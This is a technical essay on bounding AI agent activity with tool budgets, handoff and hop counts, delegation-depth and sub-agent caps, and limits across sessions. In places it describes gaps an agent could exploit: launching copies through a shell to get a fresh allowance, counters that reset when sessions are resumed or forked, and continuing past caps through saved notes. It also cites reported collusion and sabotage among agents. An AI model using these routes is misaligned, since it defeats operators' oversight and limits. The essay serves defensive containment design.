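A harness can enforce a cap silently or tell the agent how much of it remains. The agents that Liu and colleagues studied did not adjust to the cap when they weren't told how much remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 13.8 searches per question under a cap of 30 and 14.2 under a cap of 100. This is mildly reassuring for containment, because a generous cap did not by itself cause more activity.

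Telling agents about a cap can prevent much of the drop in performance that the cap would otherwise cause. Liu and colleagues added a tracker that shows the agent, after every tool result, how many calls it has used and how many remain. With a cap of ten searches and ten page visits, the agent with the tracker answered 12.8% of the questions correctly, about the same as the agent without it that was allowed 100 of each, and it made 40% fewer searches. On the coding tasks, the tracker raised the share solved under a cap of 50 from 36.8% to 55.4%, with almost the same number of calls.

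The reason this works is less clear, because the tracker came with advice for the search agents, such as making three to five varied searches at a time while at least 70% of the budget remains and a single focused one when less than 30% is left. The coding agents received a similar prompt. The experiment did not separate the effect of this advice from the effect of knowing the number.

In other experiments, agents barely responded to a larger budget or spent more of it unnecessarily. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tested agents with tight and loose budgets. On 115 questions that called for an expensive research tool, GPT-5.4 never used the tool with a tight budget and used it on only three questions with a loose one, which easily covered the cost. On other tasks, where cheap sources were enough, a Gemini model used the expensive tool 1.4% of the time with a tight budget and 19.4% with a loose one.

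Agents are also poor judges of when to give up or finish. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *BAGEN* that five leading models were consistently too optimistic about their remaining budget and kept spending on tasks that were likely to fail. Stopping early would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs. Yang and colleagues asked an agent, at its first passing test, whether it wanted to submit its work. It agreed in only 6–7% of 439 cases, though its code was already correct in most of the cases where it continued. They used a fairly small open model with extended reasoning turned off, so stronger models may do better. For now, a harness should not rely on the agent to stop itself.

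An announced budget might also make an agent rush. The harness in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports the budget each time the agent uses another tenth of it, and at nine tenths tells the agent to finish on that turn with its best answer so far. This is sensible for a puzzle, but an agent halfway through moving a database might respond by skipping a check or leaving the data in two places. The higher scores in Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that their agents did not become careless overall. These studies measured accuracy and cost, though, not whether agents under pressure took more dangerous actions.

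The unit of the budget affects whether agents have a reason to pack more into each call. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a different prompt for each of two budget types on tasks where agents write code to operate apps. When the budget counts steps, the prompt tells the agent to put several app requests into one block of code, because a whole block counts as one step. When the budget counts requests, the prompt explains that combining them does not reduce the count. Because the prompts recommend these strategies, they don't show what agents would do unprompted, but the incentive exists with or without the advice. A harness that announces a turn limit gives even a well-behaved agent a reason to write larger scripts, which are harder for a monitor to check. Liu and colleagues avoided this by counting every search query separately,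 even when the agent sent several in one call.

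## Limits on handoffs between agents

Two agents can get stuck handing the same task back and forth, even if each stays well within its own turn cap. To stop this, the harness has to count handoffs across all the agents. When the agents belong to different companies, no single harness can do this, so the count has to be passed along with the task.

### What passes from one agent to the next

A model requests a handoff much as it requests any other action. According to *Handoffs*, OpenAI's toolkit presents each permitted handoff to the model as a tool, with a name such as transfer_to_refund_agent. When the model calls this tool, the harness makes the refund agent the current agent and continues the loop. The first agent does nothing more unless another agent hands the task back to it.

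Frameworks differ in how much of the earlier activity they pass to the new agent. OpenAI's framework passes on the whole conversation unless the developer adds a filter, such as one that removes all tool calls. Microsoft's Agent Framework copies user and agent messages to every participant but leaves out tool calls, including handoff calls. Strands Agents uses the term "swarm" for a group of agents that hand off to one another. In its Python version, the receiving agent gets the original request, a message from the previous agent, notes from earlier agents and a list of the agents that have worked on the task. The TypeScript version passes only the message and any data the previous agent attached.

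Instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page reach an agent as a tool result. If the harness leaves tool results out of a handoff, the next agent receives those instructions only if the first agent repeats them. But leaving out handoff calls removes the clearest evidence that agents are handing a task around in a loop.

### A loop between two agents

Suppose a customer complains that an app crashed during a payment and charged her twice. The company's billing agent may refund a duplicate charge once the support agent confirms a fault. The support agent investigates faults and sends all questions about money to billing.

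1. The billing agent reads the complaint and hands the customer to support to confirm the fault.
2. The support agent tests the app, finds that it works now, and hands the customer back because the open question is about a charge.
3. The billing agent still has no confirmation, so it hands the customer to support again.
4. The support agent tests the app again, gets the same result and hands the customer back.

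Steps 3 and 4 can repeat forever. Both agents are following their instructions, and neither is responsible for the outcome once it has handed the customer over. Since nothing changes between visits, the models will probably make the same decisions each time, although chance variation in their answers might eventually break the loop. Better instructions would fix this case, but a company with many agents is unlikely to foresee every gap in their instructions.

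A turn cap on each agent does not help if the counter restarts each time the agent receives control. The support agent needs only two turns each time, one to test the app and one to hand over.

### Caps, time limits and permitted routes

The main frameworks bound such a loop in quite different ways:

| Framework | What bounds a handoff loop by default | What a developer can add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 turns, shared by all agents in the run | A rule that switches off a particular handoff |
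| Strands Agents (Python) | 20 visits, or 15 minutes in total | A test for repetition |
| Strands Agents (TypeScript) | Nothing | A cap on visits, a time limit |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | No cap in the handoff settings | Restricted routes, a stopping condition (Python only), a counter in the developer's own code |

OpenAI has no separate cap on handoffs, but its ordinary turn cap covers them because a handoff continues the same run. If each visit takes two turns, the default cap of 10 turns ends the billing loop with an error after five visits. A developer can end the loop without an error, because each handoff can have a function that controls whether it is available. If that function disabled the transfer to billing after its second use, the support agent would have to answer the customer itself or say that it cannot.

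The Python version of Strands Agents has one setting for the maximum number of handoffs and another for the maximum number of iterations, both 20 by default. The source code in *strands.multiagent.swarm* compares both with the number of visits so far, so only the lower setting has any effect. A visit can contain many turns and lasts at most five minutes by default. The code checks the 15-minute limit on the whole swarm at the same point as the visit count, so it seems that an agent that starts just before the deadline can keep working until its own five minutes are over. In the TypeScript version, a developer who sets neither a cap nor a time limit gets a one-time warning that the swarm can run indefinitely.

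Microsoft relies more on restricting which agents can hand off to which. *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (Microsoft, 2026) describes an online shop where the returns agent can pass suspicious cases to a fraud agent, which cannot pass them on. If the permitted routes never lead back to an earlier agent, a task cannot reach the same agent twice without a new message from the user, so there are no loops to count. But this also rules out returning work, which is often useful. In another Microsoft example, a writer agent can send a draft back to a researcher agent for more sources. Even in the shop, the returns and orders agents can pass customers to each other, so they could loop. In the Python version, every agent can hand off to every other unless the developer specifies the routes.

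Microsoft's framework also normally pauses for the user's input when an agent replies without handing off. An experimental autonomous mode sends an automatic reply instead, and a developer can limit the number of turns, for example to three per agent. Neither the pause nor the turn limit does much to stop the billing loop, because the agents in it hand the customer over instead of replying.

Microsoft's *Ensure handoff reliability and context preservation*, a training unit for developers, recommends at most three or four handoffs, far fewer than Strands' default, because the accumulated conversation becomes expensive and starts to affect the model's performance. It also recommends sending a task to a central agent for human review after two failed handoffs to different agents. Developers have to write the handoff counter themselves. Microsoft's sample code adds one for each output of the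 workflow, so it might miss a handoff by an agent that produces no output. The Python version also emits a specific event for every handoff, and counting those events looks safer.

### Detecting repetition

Strands' Python version can also check for a small group of agents passing a task around, though this check is off by default. The developer chooses a window of recent visits and the minimum number of different agents that must appear in it. In Strands' main example, the last eight visits must include at least three different agents. The billing loop fails this check after eight visits, well before the default cap of 20.

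This test is easy to configure wrongly. The sample code in Strands Agents' *Multi-agent patterns* uses a window of six and a minimum of two different agents. The harness stops a swarm only if the number of different agents is below the minimum, so the test would never detect the billing loop, which has exactly two agents, though the example's cap of ten would end it.

Even with the better settings, the test makes both kinds of error:

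| Sequence of visits | Different agents in the last eight | Result with a window of eight and a minimum of three |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and support alternate with no progress | 2 | Stopped |
| A coder and a reviewer alternate, fixing a real defect each time | 2 | Stopped, although the work is legitimate |
| Billing, support and fraud pass a customer around in a circle | 3 | Not stopped until the cap of 20 |
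| Support reads an attacker's message and hands off to a refund agent, which pays | Window not full | Not stopped |

Raising the minimum to four agents would catch three agents handing off in a circle, but it would also stop any three agents that legitimately needed eight visits. In a swarm of two agents, a minimum of three is a cap of eight visits.

A harness could check for progress instead. Strands' Python agents write their findings into a shared set of notes, so the harness could stop a swarm when an agent receives a task again and the notes have not changed since its last turn. This check would let the coder and reviewer continue, but it would not stop an agent that rewords its note every time.

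None of these tests stops the refund in the last row, which takes a single handoff. Permissions are more useful here. One of Microsoft's examples allows only the returns agent to hand off to the refund agent, and another requires a person to approve each refund.

### Counts that travel with the message

All these limits depend on one harness that takes part in every handoff. Computer networks rarely have such a central point, and engineers found another solution long before AI agents existed.

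If the routing tables of two internet routers each wrongly list the other router as the next stop, a packet can bounce between them. The Internet Protocol therefore gives each packet a time-to-live field. The sender sets this field to a number no higher than 255, each router subtracts one, and the router that brings the number to zero discards the packet. Routers don't need to store a record of the packet or its route. This kind of counter is called a hop count, where a hop is one step from one system to the next.

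Each mail server that handles an email adds a line to the email's header to record that it received the message. To stop forwarding loops, a server can reject a message that has collected too many of these lines, and the mail standard suggests a threshold of at least 100. This works when servers keep forwarding the same message, but two out-of-office autoresponders can still reply to each other forever, because each reply is a new message with a new header.

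A more recent example is Lambda, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that runs customers' code in response to events. In *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*, Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande describe a function that takes orders from one queue and should put the processed orders in another. Because of a configuration mistake, it puts them back in the first queue, which triggers the function again.

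Lambda detects recursive loops with a counter in a tracing header that accompanies each event. The header identifies the function and records how many times the event has invoked it. AWS's software library increases the count when the function sends the event on. According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, Lambda blocks the next invocation after approximately 16 in one chain of requests. The feature is on by default and has covered all of AWS's commercial regions since August 31, 2026 (AWS, 2026).

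When loop detection launched in July 2023, the count could pass through two messaging services, SQS and SNS, and through direct calls between functions (AWS, 2023). AWS has since added S3, which stores files, and custom event buses in EventBridge, which routes events. Lambda can't detect a loop that passes through another service, such as the database DynamoDB, or one where the function uses an AWS library too old to update the header. AWS therefore also recommends alarms for unusual activity and spending.

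Lambda's loop detection can also stop legitimate work. If two functions trigger each other to fetch a long list page by page, Lambda stops them after about 16 rounds unless the developer has switched detection off for them. Queues can deliver several messages in a batch, and Puthran and colleagues explain that Lambda applies the highest count in the batch to all of it, so one looping message can block others that are fine. A metric records the stop at once, but the email alert can take up to three and a half hours.

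Lambda avoids a weakness of Strands' repetition test by counting invocations of each function separately. This can catch loops of any size while allowing long chains of different functions. An agent framework could similarly limit how often each agent may receive the same task. With a limit of four visits per agent, a loop of three agents would end after 12 visits, but a task could still pass through ten different specialists. The limit would still stop the coder and reviewer after four visits each.

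A hop count passed along with each handoff works only if every system preserves and updates it. Suppose a loop runs through ten systems with a limit of 16 hops, and one system drops the count. The count restarts on every lap and never exceeds ten, so the limit never stops the loop.

### Agents from different vendors

A handoff count is harder to preserve when the agents are language models. A router forwards the packet it received, but an agent usually writes a new message, as an out-of-office responder does, so the count can be lost. The harness, rather than the model, would have to copy the count from the incoming task to the outgoing one.

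The companies also need a common place to put the count. A2A (Agent2Agent) is an open protocol through which agents from different vendors send each other tasks. The sender normally waits for a result, so this is closer to delegation than to a handoff, but tasks can still go around in a circle. Version 1.0 has no standard field for a hop count. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the parts of a message, including its content, several identifiers, references to related tasks and free-form metadata. The task record in Google Cloud's *Task* has no hop count field either.

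Task and conversation IDs are not a reliable way to track handoffs, because the receiving side generates both. If company A's agent sends a problem to company B, and B's agent sends it back as a new request, A's system may record it as an unrelated task in a new conversation. B's agent can list the earlier task as a reference, but it doesn't have to.

Companies could put a hop count in the metadata, or define a protocol extension and mark it as required. An agent that required the extension could reject callers that didn't send a count, but it couldn't tell whether a caller had copied the number from an earlier request or started again at zero.

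Signed records could partly solve this. Sarker (2026), in a proposal to the internet's main standards body, notes that A2A does not define delegation chains that a recipient can verify cryptographically. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding such a chain to the digital tokens that give agents access to services. The chain is meant to support audits and keep agents from gaining extra privileges along the way, but a recipient could also count its entries and refuse a chain that was too long. An agent with its own credentials might still be able to request a new token and start a new chain.

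Until there is a standard count, each company has to detect loops from its own side. Microsoft documents an add-on for A2A servers that looks for feedback loops and limits how many requests each sender can make, to 30 a minute in the example. Agents are slow enough that a loop could stay far below this rate. If two agents each take ten seconds to handle a request, each receives three requests a minute from the other, or 4,320 a day.

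Investigating a suspected loop is also difficult. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), notes that one request can cross from A2A into an agent that calls further tools, and that each layer is monitored separately. The guide recommends organizing logs by task and conversation ID. This works within one company but can miss the connection when a task comes back under new IDs.

A company could instead count visits by something that stays the same when agents reword the task, such as an order number. If its billing system allowed three automated visits per order and sent the fourth to a person, the loop would stop without the other company's help. The system would need to take the order number from the company's own records rather than from the agent's message, because an agent that could supply a different number each time could restart the count.

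## Limits on delegation depth and on the number of sub-agents

Unlike a handoff, which only passes a task along, delegation adds an agent, and the new agent may be able to add more. Harnesses limit this growth by capping delegation depth, the number of sub-agents, or both. By default, one popular product allows at most six sub-agents at a time, while another allows thousands.

### How a harness tracks depth

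The main agent is at depth zero. When an agent asks for a sub-agent, the harness compares the agent's own depth with the maximum. If there is room, it starts the sub-agent and records it as one level deeper:

```
start_subagent(parent, task):
    if parent.depth >= max_depth:
        return "depth limit reached"
    if running_children(parent) >= max_children:
        return "too many sub-agents"
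    child = new_agent(task)
    child.depth = parent.depth + 1
    run child
```

The harness records the delegation depth, so an agent can't change it by rewording the task or by obeying instructions hidden in a web page. Depth is therefore easier to track than handoffs between companies, where the count can get lost.

A harness can refuse a request with an error, as above, or it can withhold the tool that starts sub-agents from any agent at the maximum depth. Withholding the tool saves turns, because the model doesn't keep making requests that will fail. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a documentation page for Claude Code, describes both methods. Ordinary sub-agents at the limit don't get the tool, but a fork, which is a sub-agent that starts with its parent's conversation and exactly the same tools, keeps it and gets an error when it tries to use it.

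OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, records each sub-agent's role and ancestry when the sub-agent starts. But according to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, the current depth setting overrides the recorded role. If an operator lowers the maximum depth while agents are still spawning sub-agents, those at or beyond the new limit lose their spawning tools. This lets the operator stop runaway growth without ending all the work in progress.

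Developers can also restrict which types of sub-agent an agent may start, though it is easy to get this wrong. In Claude Code, a developer can give the main agent a list of permitted types, such as "worker" and "researcher". If the developer puts the same list in a sub-agent's definition, Claude Code ignores the list, and the sub-agent can start other types too, as long as it has not reached the depth limit.

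### Default limits in three products

| Product | Maximum depth | Sub-agents at one time | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI), June 2026 | 1 | 6 open | All sub-agents together |
| OpenClaw, October 2026 | 5 | 5 active | Each parent's own children |
| Claude Code (Anthropic), November 2026 | 3 | 20 running | The whole session |

Codex has the strictest defaults. Its main agent can start sub-agents, but they cannot start any of their own. OpenAI recommends keeping this setting unless a developer needs deeper delegation, because a higher limit can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated fan-out, where each sub-agent splits its part of the task again. Codex also starts sub-agents only when the user explicitly asks for them.

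Anthropic has changed Claude Code's default limit on delegation depth more than once. In June, Anthropic (2026) first let sub-agents start sub-agents of their own, with a cap of five levels "to prevent runaway concurrent trees". A July release turned nesting off by default and introduced a cap of 20 sub-agents running at once, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026). By November the default limit was three levels.

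The cap of 20 has several exceptions. It does not apply in sessions that use the ultracode setting. A fork that the user starts counts toward the cap but is never blocked by it. Claude can also resume a finished sub-agent without a check against the cap, so it could let 20 sub-agents finish, start 20 more and then resume the original 20, leaving 40 running. Agents in other features, such as agent teams, have their own limits.

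### How large a tree can grow

Suppose every agent starts *b* sub-agents, down to a maximum depth of *d*. There are *b* sub-agents at depth one, *b*² at depth two, and so on. The total is

N = b + b² + … + b^d

Multiplying both sides by *b* and subtracting the original equation leaves bN − N = b^(d+1) − b, which gives a shorter formula for any fan-out above one:

N = b(b^d − 1) / (b − 1)

The next table uses a fan-out of five and gives every agent, including the main one, a cap of 50 turns.

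| Maximum depth | Sub-agents | Total turns allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no delegation) | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 5 | 300 |
| 2 | 30 | 1,550 |
| 3 | 155 | 7,800 |
| 5 | 3,905 | 195,300 |

No agent in the bottom row exceeds 50 turns, but the whole tree can take 195,300 turns, which would cost about $3,900 at two cents a turn. The number of operations could be far higher than the number of turns.

The bottom row matches OpenClaw's default limits of five active children per parent and a depth of five. Each parent has its own allowance rather than sharing the main agent's, and parents stay active while they wait for their children, so all 3,905 sub-agents could be active at once. The user's computer or the model provider's rate limits would probably keep the number far lower, and few real tasks divide so evenly. Still, a user who reads "five children per agent" is unlikely to expect thousands of sub-agents.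 OpenClaw lets users raise the five to 20, which would allow about 3.4 million active sub-agents at a depth of five.

In the largest tree in the table, 80% of the sub-agents are in the deepest layer. Reducing the maximum depth from five to four would leave 780 of the 3,905 sub-agents, while reducing the fan-out from five to four would leave 1,364. If every agent takes one minute to start its children, a person who checks after four minutes sees 780 sub-agents, and a minute later there are 3,905.

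Depth caps work best against chains in which each agent passes its whole task to one sub-agent. The number of sub-agents then equals the depth of the chain, so a cap of three ends it after three sub-agents. Limiting a main agent that starts a thousand sub-agents directly requires a cap on the number of sub-agents, because all of them are at depth one and a depth cap has no effect.

### Agents running and agents started

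Every sub-agent cap in the product table limits how many sub-agents can exist at one time. An agent can start another when one finishes, so the caps don't limit how many it starts in total. Anthropic states that Claude Code has no limit on the total over a session.

If sub-agents last three minutes on average, a cap of 20 running agents allows 400 an hour, or 9,600 a day. In general, when every place is in use,

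sub-agents started ≈ cap × time / average lifetime

Sub-agents that fail quickly soon free their places, so a runaway main agent that keeps retrying can start more of them than one whose sub-agents do useful work. If each fails after six seconds, the formula gives 12,000 starts an hour under the same cap.

Legitimate projects also start far more agents than they run at once. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents at Anthropic that wrote a compiler able to build Linux. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. A cap of 16 running agents would never have interrupted it. Codex has an experimental feature that starts one sub-agent for every row of a data file. With 600 rows, six sub-agents running at a time and the default time limit of 30 minutes per sub-agent, a job could run for 50 hours without exceeding any of these limits.

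A cap on the number of agents running at once limits the total time they can spend working per hour. With a cap of 20, they can do at most 20 agent-hours of work each hour, whether the session uses 20 sub-agents or 12,000 in total. If the session also has a time limit, total agent-hours are capped too. Without a time limit, the cap restricts only the speed of the work, much as a rate limit does.

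A lifetime cap would instead limit the total number of sub-agents started, including those that have finished. It would quickly catch a main agent whose sub-agents keep failing, but it would also wrongly stop large projects. Carlini's team would have needed a limit of about 2,000 if each session counted as a new agent, and a limit that high would let a runaway agent start many sub-agents before it was stopped. A pause for review after, say, 100 sub-agents seems better than a hard stop. Another option is to have the whole tree of agents share one allowance.

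A lifetime count of sub-agents should include resumed agents. In Claude Code, a developer can cap a sub-agent's turns, but when the sub-agent reaches the cap, Claude receives its partial output and can resume it. The parent agent therefore decides whether the sub-agent continues. This is reasonable if the sub-agent only needed more turns, but the cap provides little protection if the parent agent is confused or working for an attacker.

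Caps on the number of agents running at once can also cause a deadlock, in which every agent is waiting for another to finish. Suppose 20 sub-agents occupy all 20 places and each wants to start a child before it continues. If the harness makes their requests wait for a free place, no place ever becomes free. Claude Code avoids this by refusing the request at once and returning an error with an instruction not to retry, so the sub-agent can do the work itself. OpenClaw's separate allowance for each parent also prevents this deadlock, but it is why the tree can grow so large.

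### Stopping a tree

A cap on new sub-agents does not stop the ones already running. If a tree has 155 sub-agents when it reaches its limit, all 155 can continue until they finish or reach their own limits. Together they can do much more work past the limit than a single agent finishing its last turn.

Stopping the main agent contains a run only if the harness also stops that agent's descendants. In OpenClaw, cancelling a parent cancels everything below it. If a user resets a conversation and some of its sub-agents fail to stop, OpenClaw reports the failure and keeps the conversation so the user can inspect what is still running and try again. In some configurations of Claude Code, a nested sub-agent can outlast the one that started it and then report to the main conversation. Capping the turns of a middle layer therefore may not stop the agents beneath it.

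### Distance from the user

Depth affects oversight even when there are few sub-agents. An ordinary sub-agent in Claude Code does not see the user's conversation. Claude writes it a new message describing the task, and a sub-agent that delegates part of its work does the same. Most sub-agents automatically load the standing rules in a project's instruction files. But if the user gives a rule only in conversation, such as that nobody should touch the customer database, a sub-agent learns of it only if its parent repeats it. If each agent repeats the rule 95% of the time, it reaches 86% of agents at depth three and 77% at depth five. The 95% figure is assumed, but some loss at each level seems likely.

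A sub-agent's report can lose information on its way back to the user. OpenClaw passes results up one level at a time, and each agent sees only the reports of its direct children. If a sub-agent at depth three deletes the wrong file and reports it, three other agents have to pass the report on before the user reads it. Claude Code helps by displaying the tree of sub-agents in the terminal, where the user can open any of them, but few users will read dozens of histories. Codex's limit of one level avoids most of this problem. Caps on the number of sub-agents don't address it, since a chain of only three sub-agents is deep enough for a report to get lost.

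### An older argument about depth

Engineers designing a digital certificate system called SPKI argued about delegation depth in the 1990s. An SPKI certificate was a signed statement that could give the holder of a cryptographic key a permission, such as access to a file, and the holder might then pass that permission on to others. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) reports that the designers split into three camps.

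One camp wanted no control over delegation. It argued that people who were forbidden to delegate could still lend somebody their key or set up a service that signed requests for others, so a ban would be ineffective and might encourage bad security habits. Another camp wanted a yes-or-no setting. For example, the US Commerce Department might let a manufacturer declare its own encryption software exportable, but want a direct legal agreement with every manufacturer. It would then forbid the manufacturer to pass the permission on. The third camp wanted a numerical limit on how far a permission could spread.

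The original design set a numeric limit on delegation depth, but the group rejected it in favor of the yes-or-no setting, mainly because nobody could predict the right depth. A holder might always need one more level, for instance to create a temporary key for a laptop. The group also saw that limiting depth does not limit width, so it is "not a tight control on proliferation".

X.509, the standard for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, does include a numeric depth limit. In the profile of X.509 published by the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, one field specifies whether the holder of a certificate may issue further certificates. An optional path-length field limits how many further issuing authorities can follow in the chain of certificates. An authority with a path length of zero cannot create another authority beneath it, but it can still certify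 any number of websites, so SPKI's objection about width applies here too. The right depth is probably easier to predict in X.509, because an organization that issues certificates usually plans its hierarchy in advance.

Anthropic's move from five levels to one and then to three suggests that the right depth is hard to predict for agents as well. A wrong guess does less damage with agents, though, because a sub-agent at the limit does the work itself, and an operator who needs another level can change a setting. A limit written into a certificate stays there until somebody issues a new one. The objection about width is also easier to answer for agents, because a harness starts every sub-agent and can count them all, whereas SPKI holders could issue certificates without asking anyone. The objection is therefore a better reason to cap the number of sub-agents than to drop the depth cap.

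The argument for no control is harder to dismiss. A sub-agent that has no tool for starting others may still have a shell, which it might use to launch a new copy of the agent program. The harness could then treat the copy as a main agent at depth zero, with its own full allowance. SPKI's designers hoped that people would value their keys too much to lend them, or that hardware would prevent copying. Agents have no such reason to avoid launching copies, so a developer needs a sandbox that prevents it.

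The designers also saw no point in stopping people who could delegate a permission from using it themselves, since they could always create a second key and delegate to that. Similarly, taking the email tool away from a main agent achieves little if the agent can start a sub-agent that has the tool. OpenClaw deals with this by making sub-agents inherit tool restrictions.

### Large teams that work

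Low limits would rule out some of agents' most impressive work. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the solution with a computer-checkable proof. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the work took 10,000 agents 88 hours. That is 500 times as many agents as Claude Code runs at once by default.

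Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic, one lead and 999 helpers, that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. If the helpers had all worked the whole time and the work could be divided perfectly, a team of 20 would have needed about 60 days.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic had already produced such a proof in 11 days with dozens of agents, so a smaller team does not have to take months. The larger team used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long, but it had a newer model and 47 proved lemmas from the earlier project. The earlier team, though, had a researcher to direct it and a platform built for this kind of work. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having more agents.

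This team was very wide but not deep. A depth cap of one would have allowed it, but any of the default caps on the number of sub-agents would have blocked it. The researchers gave each agent its own virtual machine, a shell, a file editor, software for checking proofs, and access to a shared code repository and database. They did not list a tool for starting more agents. They also chose the team's size of 1,000 in advance, whereas an agent that reaches 1,000 sub-agents through its own repeated delegation does so without people having chosen that number.

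The run also had a deadline, and the harness sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going. Most of the containment came from other controls. The sandboxes were cut off from the internet, a classifier screened all shell commands and file changes before they took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed what the agents did. These controls apply to each action, so a larger team does not in itself weaken them, though it gives them more chances to miss something.

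In earlier attempts, hardware accidentally capped the number of agents. When the agents shared one machine, it reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to be stopped or restarted. This is a poor form of containment because it interrupts useful and harmful work alike, at a point nobody chose.

Large teams of agents bring risks that a single agent does not. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. It also reports that agents cooperate well when they can treat one another like tools, with clear inputs and outputs, but have trouble treating one another as long-lived equals with goals of their own. This favors delegation with a clear hierarchy over a loose group of peers.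 A cap on the number of sub-agents would limit how many could collude, but it would not prevent collusion, which takes only two agents.

A low default limit still allows large teams of agents if a person can raise it for a particular run. Most users never need 1,000 agents, and those who do can take the time to set up sandboxes and monitoring first. Codex and Claude Code both let users set these limits in configuration files, so the agents must not be able to edit those files.

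## Work spread over many runs, sessions and agents

A developer who caps an agent at 50 turns may expect the task to take at most 50 turns. But the cap applies to one run, and a task can continue through dozens of runs. A limit only bounds activity within the scope of its counter:

total activity ≤ cap × number of times a counter starts from zero

The second factor is easy to overlook because ordinary software restarts counters all the time.

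### Where counters start again

Strands applies each cap on turns or tokens to one invocation, meaning one call from the developer's program to the agent. Strands Agents states that the counters are "not cumulative across reuses of the same agent". A program that calls an agent ten times with a cap of 50 turns per call can therefore use up to 500 turns, even if the agent keeps its conversation history throughout. By default, Strands refuses a second call while the first is still in progress, so the ten calls have to run one after another.

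Anthropic's toolkit lets a program resume a session that ended at a turn or spending limit. Anthropic lists this as a common reason to resume and advises developers to set a higher limit when they do. The program chooses the limit each time, so it also controls the session's total. The program can also fork a session, which creates a copy with the same history and a new ID. If a gateway counts by session ID, the copy may get its own allowance, even though it can edit the same files as the original. For work that moves between machines, Anthropic suggests, among other options, saving the important results and putting them in the prompt of a new session. A counter would then have no shared ID to link the two sessions.

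Crashes and retries also restart counters. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that stores each session's log outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a replacement reads the log and resumes from the last event. The crash would erase a turn counter held in the harness's memory, but the replacement could recover the number by counting the turns in the log. Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry. If a scheduler tries a failed job up to three times, and the job itself tries the agent up to three times, a cap of 50 turns per run allows up to 3 × 3 × 50 = 450 turns.

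Even when nothing fails, scheduled runs can together take many more turns than the cap on each run. Anthropic gives an example script that starts an agent with a cap of 20 turns. A company that ran this script every hour would allow up to 480 turns a day.

New agents can bring new allowances as well, as they do in OpenClaw, where each parent has its own.

Some services also set limits that apply across sessions. Pokee's *Limits and errors* lists default limits of 300 turns an hour and 5,000 a day for its hosted agents, and ten sessions at once. An agent cannot get around the hourly and daily limits by starting a new session. But a turn can last 90 minutes, so it seems to mean a whole exchange with the agent. Ten sessions running 90-minute turns around the clock would complete only 160 turns a day. Pokee's daily limit of 200 million tokens is more likely to stop them than the limit on turns.

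### Continuing from notes

Many agents now keep notes that a new run can use to continue the work of an old one, even though the turn counter restarts. A cap of 50 turns per run may therefore not stop an agent from finishing a task that needs 51. When agents kept nothing between runs, each run generally had to begin the task again, so the cap would block that task however often somebody ran the agent.

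Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a directory of files that Claude can create, read, edit and delete, and that persists between sessions. A standard instruction tells Claude to look in the directory before doing anything else, to record its progress, and to assume that its context window might be reset at any moment. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends the following routine:

1. The first session writes a progress log and a checklist of features, and notes where to find any startup script.
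2. Each later session begins by reading these files.
3. Before a session ends, it updates the log with what it has finished and what remains.

Anthropic writes that this lets each new session "pick up exactly where the last one left off", and that reading the files takes seconds. It also recommends working on one feature at a time and marking a feature complete only after testing it end to end. Otherwise, a mistaken entry in the log could mislead the agent in every later session.

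Such notes are now a routine part of Anthropic's products. Each Claude Code session begins with an empty context window, but Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes how instructions written by the user and notes written by Claude carry knowledge over from earlier sessions. Anthropic also offers a plugin with a command that writes a short handoff document for the next session. Developers can do this without a special product. Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and one data file.

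Notes can help with oversight because a person can read them. A developer writing at slhck.info (2026) found Claude Code's built-in summary convenient for continuing a long task, but could not easily tell what it had kept or dropped, or which assumptions had survived. The developer now prefers to pass an explicit handoff document to a new agent, partly because this creates a natural breakpoint in the work. A reviewer could read such a document in a few minutes, whereas the full history of a long run might take hours.

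Continuing work across sessions takes effort and can fail. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that it is hard to know what later turns will need, so discarding something can cause a failure later. Anthropic's service reduces this problem by keeping the whole log available, and a new harness can go back to any part of it. This makes the work easier to continue but also gives investigators a better record.

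### The cost of a restart

Suppose a task needs *W* turns of useful work, each run has a cap of *K* turns, and each run spends *r* turns reading the notes at the start and updating them at the end. This leaves *K* − *r* turns for useful work, so the task needs

runs = W / (K − r), rounded up

Suppose a task needs 1,000 useful turns, each run is capped at 50 turns, and each run uses five of its turns on the notes needed to restart. That leaves 45 useful turns per run, so the task takes 23 runs (1,000 / 45 = 22.2). The notes use 115 turns in total, so the cap adds about 11% to the work but does not prevent any of it.

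The next table shows the same task under other caps.

| Cap per run | Runs needed | Turns spent on notes | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 30 | 3% |
| 50 | 23 | 115 | 11.5% |
| 20 | 67 | 335 | 33.5% |
| 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 100% |
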